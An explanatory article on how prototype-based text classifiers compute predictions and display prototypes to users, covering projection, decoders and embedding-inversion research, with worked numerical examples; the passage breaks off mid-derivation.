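# How text models represent prototypes and show them to users

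## What a prototype is in a text classifier and what the user sees

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts texts into classes by comparing each text with a limited set of learned reference points, called prototypes. For example, it might classify a restaurant review as negative because the review is close to several prototypes that represent complaints about service. Researchers build such models because the comparison also serves as an explanation, since the user can read the cases that led to the prediction alongside it. The general approach is called case-based reasoning. Physicians and mechanics use it when they recall earlier patients or vehicles with the same symptoms.

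Inside the model, a prototype is a vector, which is a list of numbers. The user sees words that represent this vector, and a builder has to choose those words.

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) extended prototypes from image classifiers to text and other sequences with a model called ProSeNet. Later prototype classifiers use newer and larger networks, but they keep much of ProSeNet's arithmetic, which is short enough to follow by hand.

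### From the text to the prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes. ProSeNet's tokens are words and punctuation marks. Newer models mostly use pieces of words, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two reasons for this in *Speech and Language Processing*. Many languages don't put spaces between words, and no vocabulary can cover every word that may appear. Pieces can be combined to form words that weren't in the training data.

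A network called the encoder then turns the tokens into a vector. ProSeNet's encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the tokens in order and updates an internal vector at each one. The vector after the last token is the embedding of the whole review and has 100 numbers in the restaurant experiments. BERT, a transformer encoder, is the main example in Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) chapter on encoders in *Speech and Language Processing*. It has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token, using the text on both sides of it. This vector is called a contextual token embedding because it depends on the surrounding text, so "slow" gets one vector in a complaint about waiters and another in a recipe. To represent the whole text with a single vector, a builder can use the one BERT computes for a special marker placed before the input.

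The prototype vectors are in the same space as the text embeddings, so the model can measure the distance between a prototype and a text. The model learns the prototype vectors during training. ProSeNet's training objective rewards correct predictions and penalises training texts that are far from every prototype, prototypes that are far from every training text, and pairs of prototypes that are too close together. Every few passes through the data, training also moves each prototype vector onto the embedding of a training text, which supplies the prototype's words. Ming and colleagues started with 100 prototypes for sorting reviews into two classes and 200 for sorting them into five.

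Prototypes in text classifiers can be confused with those in "prototypical networks", which Snell, Swersky and Zemel designed for classification from a handful of examples per class (*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, 2017). In these networks, a prototype is the average of the embeddings of a class's examples, and it is meant to improve accuracy rather than to be read by users.

For a new review, ProSeNet takes the straight-line distance d between the review's embedding and each prototype vector and converts it into a similarity score:

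a = exp(−d²)

A review at a distance of 0 from a prototype scores 1. The score falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.02 at a distance of 2, so even moderately distant prototypes have almost no effect on the decision.

Other models use other formulas, so a score such as 0.69 can mean different things in different models. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) uses exp(−d/10), which gives 0.90 for a distance of 1.10, while ProSeNet's formula gives 0.30. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) tried both the negated distance and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

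The last layer holds a weight for every pairing of a prototype with a class. An input's similarity to a prototype times that prototype's weight for a class is the prototype's contribution to the class, and the class's score is the sum of all the contributions:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

A standard function, softmax, then converts the scores of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1.

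Two restrictions make this sum easier to read. Ming and colleagues allow no negative weights, so a prototype can add to a class's score but never subtract from it. They also leave out the bias, a constant that many networks add to each class's score whatever the input is. With a bias, part of the score would not come from any prototype. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) set the bias to zero in *PROTOTEX* for this reason, although it had made no difference in their early experiments. Unlike ProSeNet, their model feeds distances rather than similarities to the last layer. A large distance means a poor match, so closeness to a prototype raises a class's score only where the weight is negative. Anyone who shows these weights to users has to explain or hide this reversal.

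The restrictions reduced ProSeNet's accuracy only slightly on restaurant reviews from Yelp. Over ten random splits of the data, it classified 95.5% of reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary LSTM, and both models scored 60.7% on the five-star scale. These results cover only short texts, because Ming and colleagues used reviews of fewer than 25 words, partly so that people could read and compare them in a later study.

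### A worked example

Ming and colleagues give the following explanation for the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which the model classifies as negative. Their display shows the two prototype texts, the similarities and the weights. Inverting the similarity formula gives the distances, d = √(−ln a), and multiplying each similarity by its weight gives the contributions.

| Displayed text | Similarity | Distance | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
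|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 0.61 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

The two contributions add up to 1.78. If no other prototype contributed and the positive class scored zero, softmax would turn this score into a probability of about 86% for "negative".

The model calculates its prediction from two weights and two distances, and it gets the distances from vectors, not from the sentences in the left-hand column. Replacing those sentences with any others would not change the prediction as long as the vectors stayed the same. The sentences therefore explain the prediction only to the extent that they represent their vectors accurately.

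Readers may also supply their own reasons for why a prototype sentence matches the input. "Service is really slow" shares three of its four words with the input, yet its similarity is less than half that of "good food but worst service". A plausible reason is that the better match shares the input's turn from praise to complaint; Ming and colleagues found that some of their prototypes capture such turns around the word "but". The display cannot confirm this, because a similarity score combines a hundred differences between two vectors into one number and does not show which of them mattered.

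The prototype most similar to the input does not always contribute most to the prediction, as another explanation from Ming and colleagues shows. The input is the review "excellent food. extremely clean. the staff is friendly and efficient. really good atmosphere." The model predicts "positive" with a printed probability of 1.00, and the display lists three prototypes in order of similarity. Each prototype's contribution is its similarity multiplied by its weight. The first, a review that praises the food and the salmon, contributes 1.36 (0.86 times 1.58), and the second contributes 0.84 (0.68 times 1.23). The third is the least similar but has the largest weight, so it contributes the most, 1.41 (0.50 times 2.82), and a user who reads only the first line misses it.

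The three contributions are also too small to produce the predicted probability. They sum to about 3.6, which softmax converts to at most 97%. For the probability to round to 1.00, the positive score must exceed the negative score by about 5.3, so prototypes left out of the display must have contributed at least 1.7, roughly a third of the positive score. Showing only the nearest few prototypes is reasonable, since few users would want to read a hundred, but a display could also show how much of the score those few account for.

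### Words, marks and scores

A user may see words that stand for a prototype, marks on their own text, and numbers. These look like parts of one explanation but often come from separate computations.

Friedrich and colleagues compare two explanations for the same input, a lukewarm remark about staff who are willing to help but limited in what they know. The classifier labels it negative. One explanation colours the words of the remark using LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence without using the model's internals. The other is a prototype: "They literally treat you like you are bothering them. No customer service skills." The prototype gives the user a text to compare with the input, which the colours do not, but it does not show which words of the input brought it up.

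Some marks in published examples do not come from a model. Das and colleagues, whose classifier detects propaganda in news sentences, highlight the loaded phrases in a table of examples and state that the model did not produce the highlights. In ProSeNet's printed examples, capital letters mark the words that an automatic shortening step kept, while Ming and colleagues added the blue highlighting by hand to point out similar patterns. The closest prototype to the "excellent food" review above appears on screen with "a little pricey for the proportions" in lower case, so the prototype vector does not encode those words.

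The numbers shown to users need labels as much as the marks do. A similarity in ProSeNet ranges from 0 to 1 and looks like a percentage, while a weight can be 2.82. Ming and colleagues suggest reading the weight as the model's confidence in the prototype's label, but it is not a probability. The class score uses only the product of the similarity and the weight.

Builders have tried displaying different amounts of text, which the "excellent food" review can illustrate. A whole-text display shows a complete training review beside it, such as the one about the food, the decor and the salmon. A sentence display splits the review into its four sentences and matches each with a prototype sentence, so the remark about the staff might appear next to "the waiters were lovely". A phrase display shortens the prototype to a few words, perhaps "great food". A mask or highlighting display leaves a text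 in place and marks the words that the model keeps or weights most heavily, perhaps "excellent" and "friendly".

Length is the main reason for the variety. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can see why "The food is very delicious!" resembles "Great food!". It is harder to see why a ten-sentence review resembles its prototypes if it complains about the wait, praises the food, criticizes a rude waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money, because the prototypes will also be about several things at once. Smaller units make the comparison easier to follow, but the builder has to decide where to divide the text. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), for instance, cuts sentences at commas and semicolons.

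The displayed text can also be written by a language model rather than taken from the training data. Nareti and colleagues collect the training snippets nearest to each prototype and have Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, briefly summarise their common theme. Written labels also appear in *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which builds prototypes into language models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. These models predict each next token by adding up the contributions of a few active prototypes and a remainder that the prototypes do not explain. Activations are never negative, but an active prototype can lower a token's score as well as raise it, unlike in ProSeNet. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, names each prototype from the tokens it favours and summaries of the contexts that activate it most. The paper offers these names only as lightweight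 summaries of surface behaviour. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) puts prototypes deeper in the network, in place of the attention mechanism, and finds that they come to capture concepts a person can name, such as "woman".

A summary or a name is easier to understand than a list of snippets, but it represents the vector less directly because it depends on which nearest examples were selected and how a second model described them.

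## Why a prototype vector cannot simply be turned back into words

The encoder turns words into vectors, but a learned prototype vector is usually not the embedding of any text, so there is no original wording to recover by running the encoder backwards. This makes it hard to translate the vector itself into words, which would be a more direct display than relying on nearby examples.

### Texts are isolated points

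A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, texts of exactly 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A trained encoder gives each text one embedding, so the embeddings of these texts are a finite set of separate points with gaps between them. A higher limit on length adds more points, but the set stays finite.

The gaps are wide because the space has many dimensions. ProSeNet's embeddings have 100 numbers each. If 10⁹⁴ points were spread evenly through a 100-dimensional cube, there would be only about nine along each edge. In 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's vectors, there would be fewer than two per edge. Real embeddings cluster in some regions, which leaves other regions emptier than this.

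A prototype vector can lie anywhere in the space. Training adjusts it by gradient descent, which changes each of its numbers slightly at every step to reduce the model's error. Many training objectives reward bringing the vector close to the embedding of a text, and the adjustments can do that, but they will almost never make the two equal. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the number of possible vectors finite but still far larger than the number of short texts. If each number takes up 32 bits, a list of 100 numbers can have about 10⁹⁶³ different values, and the 20-token texts account for at most 10⁹⁴ of them.

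Text also cannot change in steps as small as the vector's. The vector can move a tenth of the way from "slow" to "rude", where there is no corresponding word. The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes one token, which makes the embedding jump to another point.

The problem is easy to draw if the encoder has only two dimensions. Suppose it turns each restaurant review into two numbers from −1 to 1, the first for the reviewer's opinion of the food and the second for their opinion of the service. Training has produced a prototype vector at (0.10, −0.52), and the encoder maps four reviews to points around it.

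| Text | Food | Service | Distance from the prototype vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| the waiter was rude | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.49 |
| good food but slow service | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.51 |
| bad food and slow service | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.70 |
| the waiters were lovely | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.32 |

No review's embedding equals the prototype vector, and the two nearest are almost equally far away. ProSeNet's formula would give them similarities of 0.79 and 0.77. Users will take the prototype to be about staff if they see "the waiter was rude" and about mixed reviews if they see "good food but slow service". If one more training step moved the prototype's second number from −0.52 to −0.48, the nearest text would switch from the waiter review to the mixed one, although the model's predictions would hardly change.

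The point halfway between "good food but slow service" and "bad food and slow service" is (0.0, −0.6). These coordinates mean mediocre food and poor service. The nearest of the four texts is again "the waiter was rude", which does not mention food. More reviews would fill some of the gaps, but no finite number can fill a continuous space. In a real embedding space, the builder cannot read the coordinates either, because each number rarely has a meaning as clear as "food" or "service".

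### Why images are easier to display

Prototype classifiers for images can show something much closer to the vector itself. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built one around an autoencoder, which combines an encoder that compresses an input with a decoder that rebuilds it. For handwritten digits, their encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The decoder learns from a reconstruction loss, a penalty on the difference between each training image and its rebuilt version. The prototype vectors also consist of 40 numbers, so the decoder can draw them as if they were compressed images. Most of the 15 pictures resemble real digits, and the classifier labelled 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network.

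The method relies on continuity. Li and colleagues expect two very close vectors to produce similar-looking images, with only small differences in brightness, so a prototype near the encoding of a real image should give a realistic picture even if no image has exactly that encoding. In a second experiment, the classifier had to recognise the angle from which a car was seen, and all eleven prototypes came out in the same average colour because colour was irrelevant to the task. The method doesn't carry over to text because two words have no average that could be printed, whereas a car in an average colour still looks like a car.

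Even for images, a prototype's drawing is realistic only if the prototype is close to real data. When Li and colleagues removed the training term that keeps every prototype near at least one training image, the car prototypes stopped looking like real images. A clear drawing can also give the wrong impression of what a prototype does. One of the digit prototypes looks like a 2, but the weights link it more strongly to 7 and 8 than to 2.

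Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, report that this kind of decoder fails to draw realistic prototypes for natural images. Their model, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and instead shows part of a training photograph. Its encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, one for each region of the picture. A prototype is the size of a single grid cell, and training moves it onto the vector of a region in some training image. To find the region to display, the model calculates the prototype's similarity to each of the 49 vectors and enlarges (upsamples) the resulting map to the size of the photograph. The user sees the area with the highest similarity, such as the head of a sparrow.

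Upsampling is imprecise because one grid cell stands for a 32-by-32-pixel square. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that the highlighted region tends to cover much more than the relevant pixels. Still, the region shows the user roughly where to look.

In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) add prototypes to pretrained language models and list the difficulty of displaying them as a limitation. They state that methods such as upsampling do not transfer to language embeddings, so researchers rely on projection, which means finding the training text whose embedding is nearest to the prototype vector. They do not test this claim, but their architecture shows one reason for it. Proto-lm compares the prototypes with a single weighted average of all the token vectors, which has no grid of positions to enlarge.

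A model that keeps one vector per token has positions and would not need to enlarge them. However, each token's embedding also depends on the surrounding tokens, so the token at the best-matching position may not be what caused the match.

### Decoders for text

A developer could still follow Li and colleagues and train a decoder that writes text. Ming and colleagues considered this for ProSeNet but objected that the decoder might not turn prototypes into meaningful sequences, and that training a sequence autoencoder alongside the classifier takes a lot of computation. They chose projection instead, which at least guarantees that every displayed sequence comes from real data. Their first objection is a prediction, which they offer as a reason for their design rather than as a result.

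Das and colleagues tried a reconstruction loss in their propaganda classifier but left it out because it made training unstable, a result they report in a footnote without figures. The lack of a text decoder is unlikely to have been the whole problem, since one of their two encoders came from BART, a model already pretrained as a text autoencoder. The training goals may have conflicted. A reconstruction loss trains the encoder to preserve every word, while the classification and prototype losses train it to place texts of the same class close together whatever their wording. Li and colleagues combined these goals for small images, so the conflict may be manageable for text too.

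It is easier to examine what a decoder writes between two real sentences in an autoencoder with no classifier attached. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) moved in small steps from the vector of a sentence about buying groceries to that of a sentence about horses, decoding each point along the way. The results included "horses are to buy any animal" and "horses the favorite any animal". The decoder had been trained only to rebuild sentences from their own vectors, so nothing in its training pushed it to produce English from other points.

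Bowman and colleagues then built a variational autoencoder, which represents each sentence by a small region of the space rather than by a point. During training, the decoder must rebuild the sentence from a random point in its region. A penalty also keeps the regions close to one standard bell-shaped distribution, so together they fill the central part of the space. The decoder can then write plausible sentences for points that no training sentence occupies, and these sentences change smoothly as the point moves along a path.

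The decoder can also produce grammatical text that does not reflect the vector. It is itself a language model, so it can predict each word from the preceding words alone. This happened in most of the early training runs of Bowman and colleagues. They countered it by introducing the penalty gradually and by removing some of the preceding words from the decoder's input. Even so, in a standard language-modelling test, the term that measures how much information the vector carries made up only 2 of a total loss of 101. It rose to 15 of 125 when the decoder received no preceding words.

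In the two-dimensional example, suppose a decoder turns the prototype vector at (0.10, −0.52) into "average food and slow service". If the encoder places this sentence at (−0.3, −0.2), it lies 0.51 from the prototype vector, farther than the training review "the waiter was rude". The generated sentence is then less faithful to the model than the review, even though it is fluent and seems to describe the coordinates better. To find this out, the builder has to run the generated sentence through the classifier's own encoder and measure the residual distance, which is the distance between the prototype vector the model uses and the embedding of the displayed text.

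### Recovering real texts from their embeddings

The strongest evidence that vectors can be turned back into words comes from embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its embedding. Researchers study it mainly as a privacy threat, since many companies store embeddings of confidential documents in databases. A short text uses little of a vector's capacity. Choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits, while a vector of 100 32-bit numbers holds 3,200. The gaps between texts also make inversion easier, because two different texts rarely share an embedding.

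Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed the best-known method, vec2text. It uses two language models and works by repeated correction:

1. The first model, the inverter, receives the embedding and writes an initial guess.
2. The encoder computes the embedding of that guess.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes an improved version.
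4. The encoder embeds the new version, and the correction continues for up to 50 rounds.

Morris and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, embedded with an encoder called GTR-base. None of the initial guesses was exactly right. After 50 rounds, 40.6% were, and the figure rose to 92.0% when the search kept several candidate texts in each round instead of one. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With a different encoder, from OpenAI, the method recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of those of about 81 tokens.

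One of their examples describes a German artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had him born in August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the correct year but the wrong day and an invented town, and its embedding already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target. A fluent text can therefore have an embedding very close to the target vector and still contain false details.

The recovered words in these experiments come largely from the embeddings. Morris and colleagues applied the method to clinical notes in which other researchers had inserted made-up patient names, and it recovered 89% of the full names. General knowledge of English could not have supplied them. The correction also depends on comparing embeddings. In one test, a corrector given the embedding of its previous guess reached 52.0% exact matches after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one without it.

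Later work supports the method but reports lower recovery rates under other conditions. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproducibility study of vec2text, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), as confirming the main findings and as evidence that the published models do poorly beyond 128 tokens. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained new versions for three encoders and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They allowed only five rounds of correction with a single candidate, and ignored capitalisation when counting matches.

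| Source | Encoder | Texts | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 24.5% |
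| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | General instructions | 11.1% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | Short pieces of computer code | 6.0% |

The two sets of results differ in texts, training data and search effort, so the drop for GTR-base does not mean that the earlier figure was wrong. The high score for health questions may partly reflect stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete with little information from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not run their models with shuffled or missing embeddings, so their results cannot separate the vector's contribution from the language model's.

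Vec2text's two models also work for only one encoder, so a builder who fine-tunes a prototype classifier's encoder along with its prototypes would have to retrain both models. Training took Elaasar and Lopes between 32 and 62 hours per encoder on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids this retraining by using a language model to search for a text whose embedding is as similar as possible to the target. The method works with any encoder it can query. The search does not always find the original wording, because sentences with very similar meanings can consist of different tokens. A separate correction model then tries to restore the original from several candidates.

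### Vectors that no text produced

All of these recovery rates are for embeddings of real texts, where the search can identify the original text because the similarity reaches 1. A learned prototype vector generally has no original text, so the search can only return the closest text it finds, and there is no recovery rate to measure.

Most attempts to use inversion as an explanation also start from a vector that has a source text. *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding* (2024), for example, uses vec2text to turn the embeddings of actual conversations into readable text for people who want to understand a search system.

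Morris and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when vectors move away from real embeddings, although they were testing a defence against privacy attacks. They added random noise to GTR-base embeddings and used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap in words and short phrases, to measure how well vec2text reconstructed the texts. They also measured how well the noisy embeddings worked for document search, on a scale from 0 to 1.

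| Noise level | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Noise at the 0.01 level moves a 768-number embedding of length 1 by about 0.28. This ruined the reconstructions, but search worked almost as well as before, so the noisy vectors were evidently still near the right documents. This favours projection for prototypes, because looking up a nearby real text can still work when a vector has moved too far for its reconstruction to be useful.

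The noise test is only a rough stand-in for learned prototypes. The noise is random, whereas training moves a prototype in directions that help classification, often with an added reward for staying near real texts. Morris and colleagues also trained their models only on clean embeddings, and they note that training with noise might improve recovery. Recovered text with a low BLEU score can still preserve the gist, which may be enough to show users what a prototype represents.

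Language models that describe a vector in words are meant to handle such cases better. Ondov and colleagues argue that earlier inversion methods do not invert arbitrary vectors well. Their model, ctELM, uses a small network called an adapter to convert the embedding of a clinical-trial abstract into the kind of vector that the language model Llama 3.1 normally receives for a token. A prompt can then contain the embedding in place of a word, as in a request for a plain-language summary of the abstract. The model is also trained to rewrite the whole abstract and to list what two abstracts have in common. It generates these descriptions from the vector itself, whereas Ley and colleagues have a language model name prototypes from a selection of nearby examples.

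To test ctELM, Ondov and colleagues embed the abstract it generates and compare the result with the embedding of the original. The average cosine similarity was 0.87, against 0.82 for the best version of vec2text, even though vec2text received a separate embedding for every section of the abstract. The abstracts average 304 tokens, far more than vec2text handles reliably. The check also works without an original, so a builder could use it for prototypes by comparing the embedding of the output directly with the input vector.

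Ondov and colleagues also report that ctELM writes plausible trials for vectors between the embeddings of real ones, and that its output changes accordingly when they move a vector in a direction associated with the participants' age or sex. These tests are closer to describing a prototype than recovering a known text is. But plausible text is weak evidence that the description matches the vector, because a language model trained on about 190,000 trial abstracts will tend to write plausible trials anyway. A similarity of 0.87 also leaves room for wrong details. The model also samples its words at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on the same vector can give different descriptions.

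### Prototypes with a built-in word output

Another option is to design the prototype so that words can be read from its parts. *ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) replaces the single prototype vector with an array laid out like a small image. The model turns each token of a document into a pixel of four numbers, two for topic, one for sentiment and one for emphasis. Each sentence forms a row of up to 32 pixels, and extra rows between sentences record how topic and sentiment change. A prototype has the same layout, with eight rows for sentences and seven for the changes between them. The classifier compares a prototype with a document by aligning their rows in order, so a passage can still match if it appears slightly earlier or later than in the prototype.

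An output layer converts the four numbers in any cell of a prototype into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training rewards the model when the prototypes of a class give high probabilities to words from that class's documents. This produces a set of likely words for each position, but nothing in this step makes neighbouring words fit together, so picking the most likely word in each cell may not produce a sentence.

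There are gaps between words, just as there are between texts. The prototypes start out as the centres of clusters of documents, so a cell can hold an average of the pixels for several different words. The output layer will assign probabilities to words even if no word has a pixel close to that average. Many words will also be hard to tell apart, because each cell has only four numbers. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki don't print any decoded words or measure their quality, so it is unknown how readable the decoded prototypes are.

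Accuracy drops much more than in ProSeNet. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki trained all the models in their comparison on samples of 10,000 documents.

| Classifier | Product reviews (10 classes) | Newsgroup posts (20 classes) | Film reviews (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSemImage | 41.5% | 17.8% | 69.8% |
| Same pixels, ordinary vector prototypes | 39.1% | 17.0% | 68.9% |
| Same pixels, no prototypes | 62.1% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
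| Convolutional network for text | 61.8% | 54.8% | 84.0% |
| Hierarchical attention network | 64.7% | 57.2% | 84.9% |

On the product and film reviews, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the comparison with prototypes, since a classifier without prototypes does as well with the four-number pixels as the convolutional network does with full token vectors. On the newsgroup posts, the pixels also discard useful information. Results vary considerably between training runs, and ProtoSemImage averaged 35.4% on the product reviews over three runs.

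The word output does not appear to cause the loss. In a single run without it, accuracy on the product reviews fell from 41.5% to 33.5%.

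## Showing the nearest whole training text

Projection finds the training text nearest to a prototype vector and uses it to express the prototype in words that a person wrote. Some classifiers use this text only as a caption for the prototype, while others also change the vector during projection, which changes the model's predictions.

### The procedure

A projection onto whole training texts has up to five steps:

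1. Run every training text through the encoder and store the embeddings.
2. Measure the distance from each prototype vector to the stored embeddings and find the nearest one.
3. Attach the text with that embedding to the prototype.
4. Either overwrite the prototype vector with the embedding (replacing projection) or leave the vector as it was (display-only projection).
5. After overwriting, retrain the last layer, because its weights suit the old vectors.

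ProSeNet's restaurant classifier has about 64,000 training reviews and 100 prototypes, so each projection requires 6.4 million distances. Computers calculate these quickly, but running the encoder on every review takes longer, so Ming and colleagues project only once every four epochs (passes through the training data). To save time, Wen and Rezapour (2025), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, overwrite each prototype with the nearest comment from a random tenth of their roughly 120,000 Reddit comments. That comment is, on average, about the tenth nearest in the full set, so sampling moves the vectors further than necessary. A builder could use a sample during training and search the full set for the final projection.

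The last projection has to come after the last change to the encoder. ProtoPNet, the image classifier, projects at epochs 10, 20 and 30, and *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the same design to recordings of brain activity, notes that the prototypes move freely in between. A text attached at epoch 10 is out of date by epoch 11 because the prototype's vector has moved, and so has the text's own embedding if the encoder is still learning. Friedrich and colleagues avoid this in the whole-text version of their classifier, Proto-Trex, by projecting once, near the end of training, and then training only the last layer.

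After a user edits a prototype in ProSeNet, the model recomputes the prototype's vector at every training step by running the user's text through the current encoder. The vector therefore always matches the text as the encoder changes.

The search can cover all the training texts or only those of the prototype's class. Ming and colleagues search all of them, while Xie and colleagues assign every prototype in proto-lm to a class in advance and search only that class. A same-class search prevents a complaint from being shown for a "positive" prototype, but it can also hide the fact that the prototype lies among complaints. In the two-dimensional example above, the prototype vector was 0.49 from "the waiter was rude" and 0.51 from "good food but slow service". Suppose the prototype belongs to the positive class and the mixed review has three stars, which Ming and colleagues count as positive.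 A same-class search would show the mixed review, and the user would not learn that a plain complaint is nearer. A builder can run both searches and examine the prototypes whose results differ.

The displayed text should also match what the encoder received. Wen and Rezapour's encoder reads a comment together with the post it answers, and their examples show both, since a comment like "The system works." means little alone. Xie and colleagues cut off inputs after 512 tokens, so a builder who displayed a longer review in full would be showing users an ending that had no effect on the embedding.

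### What overwriting costs in accuracy

Overwriting a prototype vector with the embedding of the nearest training text makes the display exact, because the model then compares inputs with the embedding of the displayed text. However, training had positioned the original vector to improve predictions, and its replacement may be less useful for that purpose.

In the two-dimensional example, projection loses information. Before projection, the prototype vector at (0.10, −0.52) has a similarity of 0.77 to "good food but slow service" and 0.61 to "bad food and slow service", so it helps the model tell mixed reviews from bad ones. Projection moves it to (0, −1), the embedding of "the waiter was rude", where both similarities are 0.59. Retraining the last layer cannot recover the distinction from this prototype, because the layer receives the same number for both reviews.

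Friedrich and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on restaurant reviews, film reviews and online comments that may be toxic. They used two pretrained encoders: SBERT, a variant of BERT for comparing sentences, and the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Each figure is the mean balanced accuracy over five runs. Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight, however common it is.

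| Encoder and data | Ordinary classifier | Prototypes before projection | Prototypes after projection | Change from projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp | 94.92% | 94.13% | 93.59% | −0.54 |
| SBERT, films | 84.56% | 83.23% | 80.05% | −3.18 |
| SBERT, toxicity | 84.40% | 83.11% | 73.19% | −9.92 |
| CLIP, Yelp | 93.78% | 93.41% | 87.16% | −6.25 |
| CLIP, films | 75.49% | 73.62% | 63.52% | −10.10 |
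| CLIP, toxicity | 80.82% | 80.74% | 67.75% | −12.99 |

The SBERT scores after projection come from the paper's main comparison with ordinary classifiers. CLIP's scores in that comparison are identical to those in a separate test of projection, which indicates that both encoders were scored after projection.

In five of the six cases, projection lowers accuracy more than adding the prototypes did. On toxic comments, SBERT loses 1.3 points when prototypes replace the ordinary classifier and another 9.9 when training texts replace the learned vectors. On film reviews, CLIP falls from 73.62% to 63.52%. Guessing between two classes gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so CLIP loses more than two fifths of its advantage over guessing. These scores already include retraining the last layer. Projection also makes CLIP's results less stable, raising the margin of error on toxic comments from 0.01 to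 2.10 points.

ProSeNet also replaces each prototype vector with that of the nearest training text, but its accuracy on Yelp was within 0.1 points of an ordinary LSTM's. It had 100 prototypes for two classes, whereas Proto-Trex had ten, so a badly placed vector mattered less. Ming and colleagues also trained ProSeNet's encoder along with its prototypes, which let the encoder adapt after each projection. Friedrich and colleagues trained only Proto-Trex's prototypes and last layer. The two models also use different encoders and similarity formulas, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

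A test by Ley and colleagues supports the explanation based on the encoder. They added prototypes to a small language model already trained on children's stories and left most of its network unchanged. The average cosine similarity between a prototype and its nearest contextual token embedding was only 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained the network and prototypes together from the start. The test used token embeddings in a language model, but the same thing may happen with text embeddings in a classifier. A fixed encoder cannot move its embeddings towards the prototypes, so projection has to move the prototypes farther.

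Wen and Rezapour show that a classifier can still be accurate after its prototypes are overwritten. Their classifier has 20 prototypes per class, each starting at the centre of a cluster of training texts. It reached 83.6% accuracy on a collection of sarcastic and sincere dialogue, higher than the earlier methods they list. They do not report its accuracy before the prototypes were overwritten, so the effect of that step is unknown.

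### Leaving the vector in place

Display-only projection does not change the predictions, so it does not reduce accuracy. Xie and colleagues use it in proto-lm, which classified 95.8% of IMDb film reviews correctly with the encoder RoBERTa-large, slightly more than the 95.6% for the same encoder with an ordinary classifier. GAProtoNet also attaches the most similar training text to each prototype without overwriting the prototype, according to the 2024 paper that introduced the model. Friedrich and colleagues use display-only projection for prototypes made of words because overwriting those prototypes worked badly.

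The drawback of showing the nearest whole training text is that the similarities on the screen refer to the prototype vector, not to the text displayed beside them. If the input is at distance d from the prototype vector and the displayed text is at residual distance r from it, the triangle inequality puts the input's distance from the displayed text between |d − r| and d + r.

For example, an input at a distance of 0.5 from the prototype has a similarity of 0.78 under ProSeNet's formula. If the residual distance is 0.4, the input is between 0.1 and 0.9 from the displayed text, so its similarity to that text is between 0.44 and 0.99. With a weight of 2.1, the prototype contributes 1.64 to the class score, while the displayed text would contribute between 0.93 and 2.08 if it were used as the prototype.

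The extremes occur only when the input, the prototype vector and the text lie on a straight line. Writing x for the input's embedding, p for the prototype vector and t for the text's embedding gives the exact relation:

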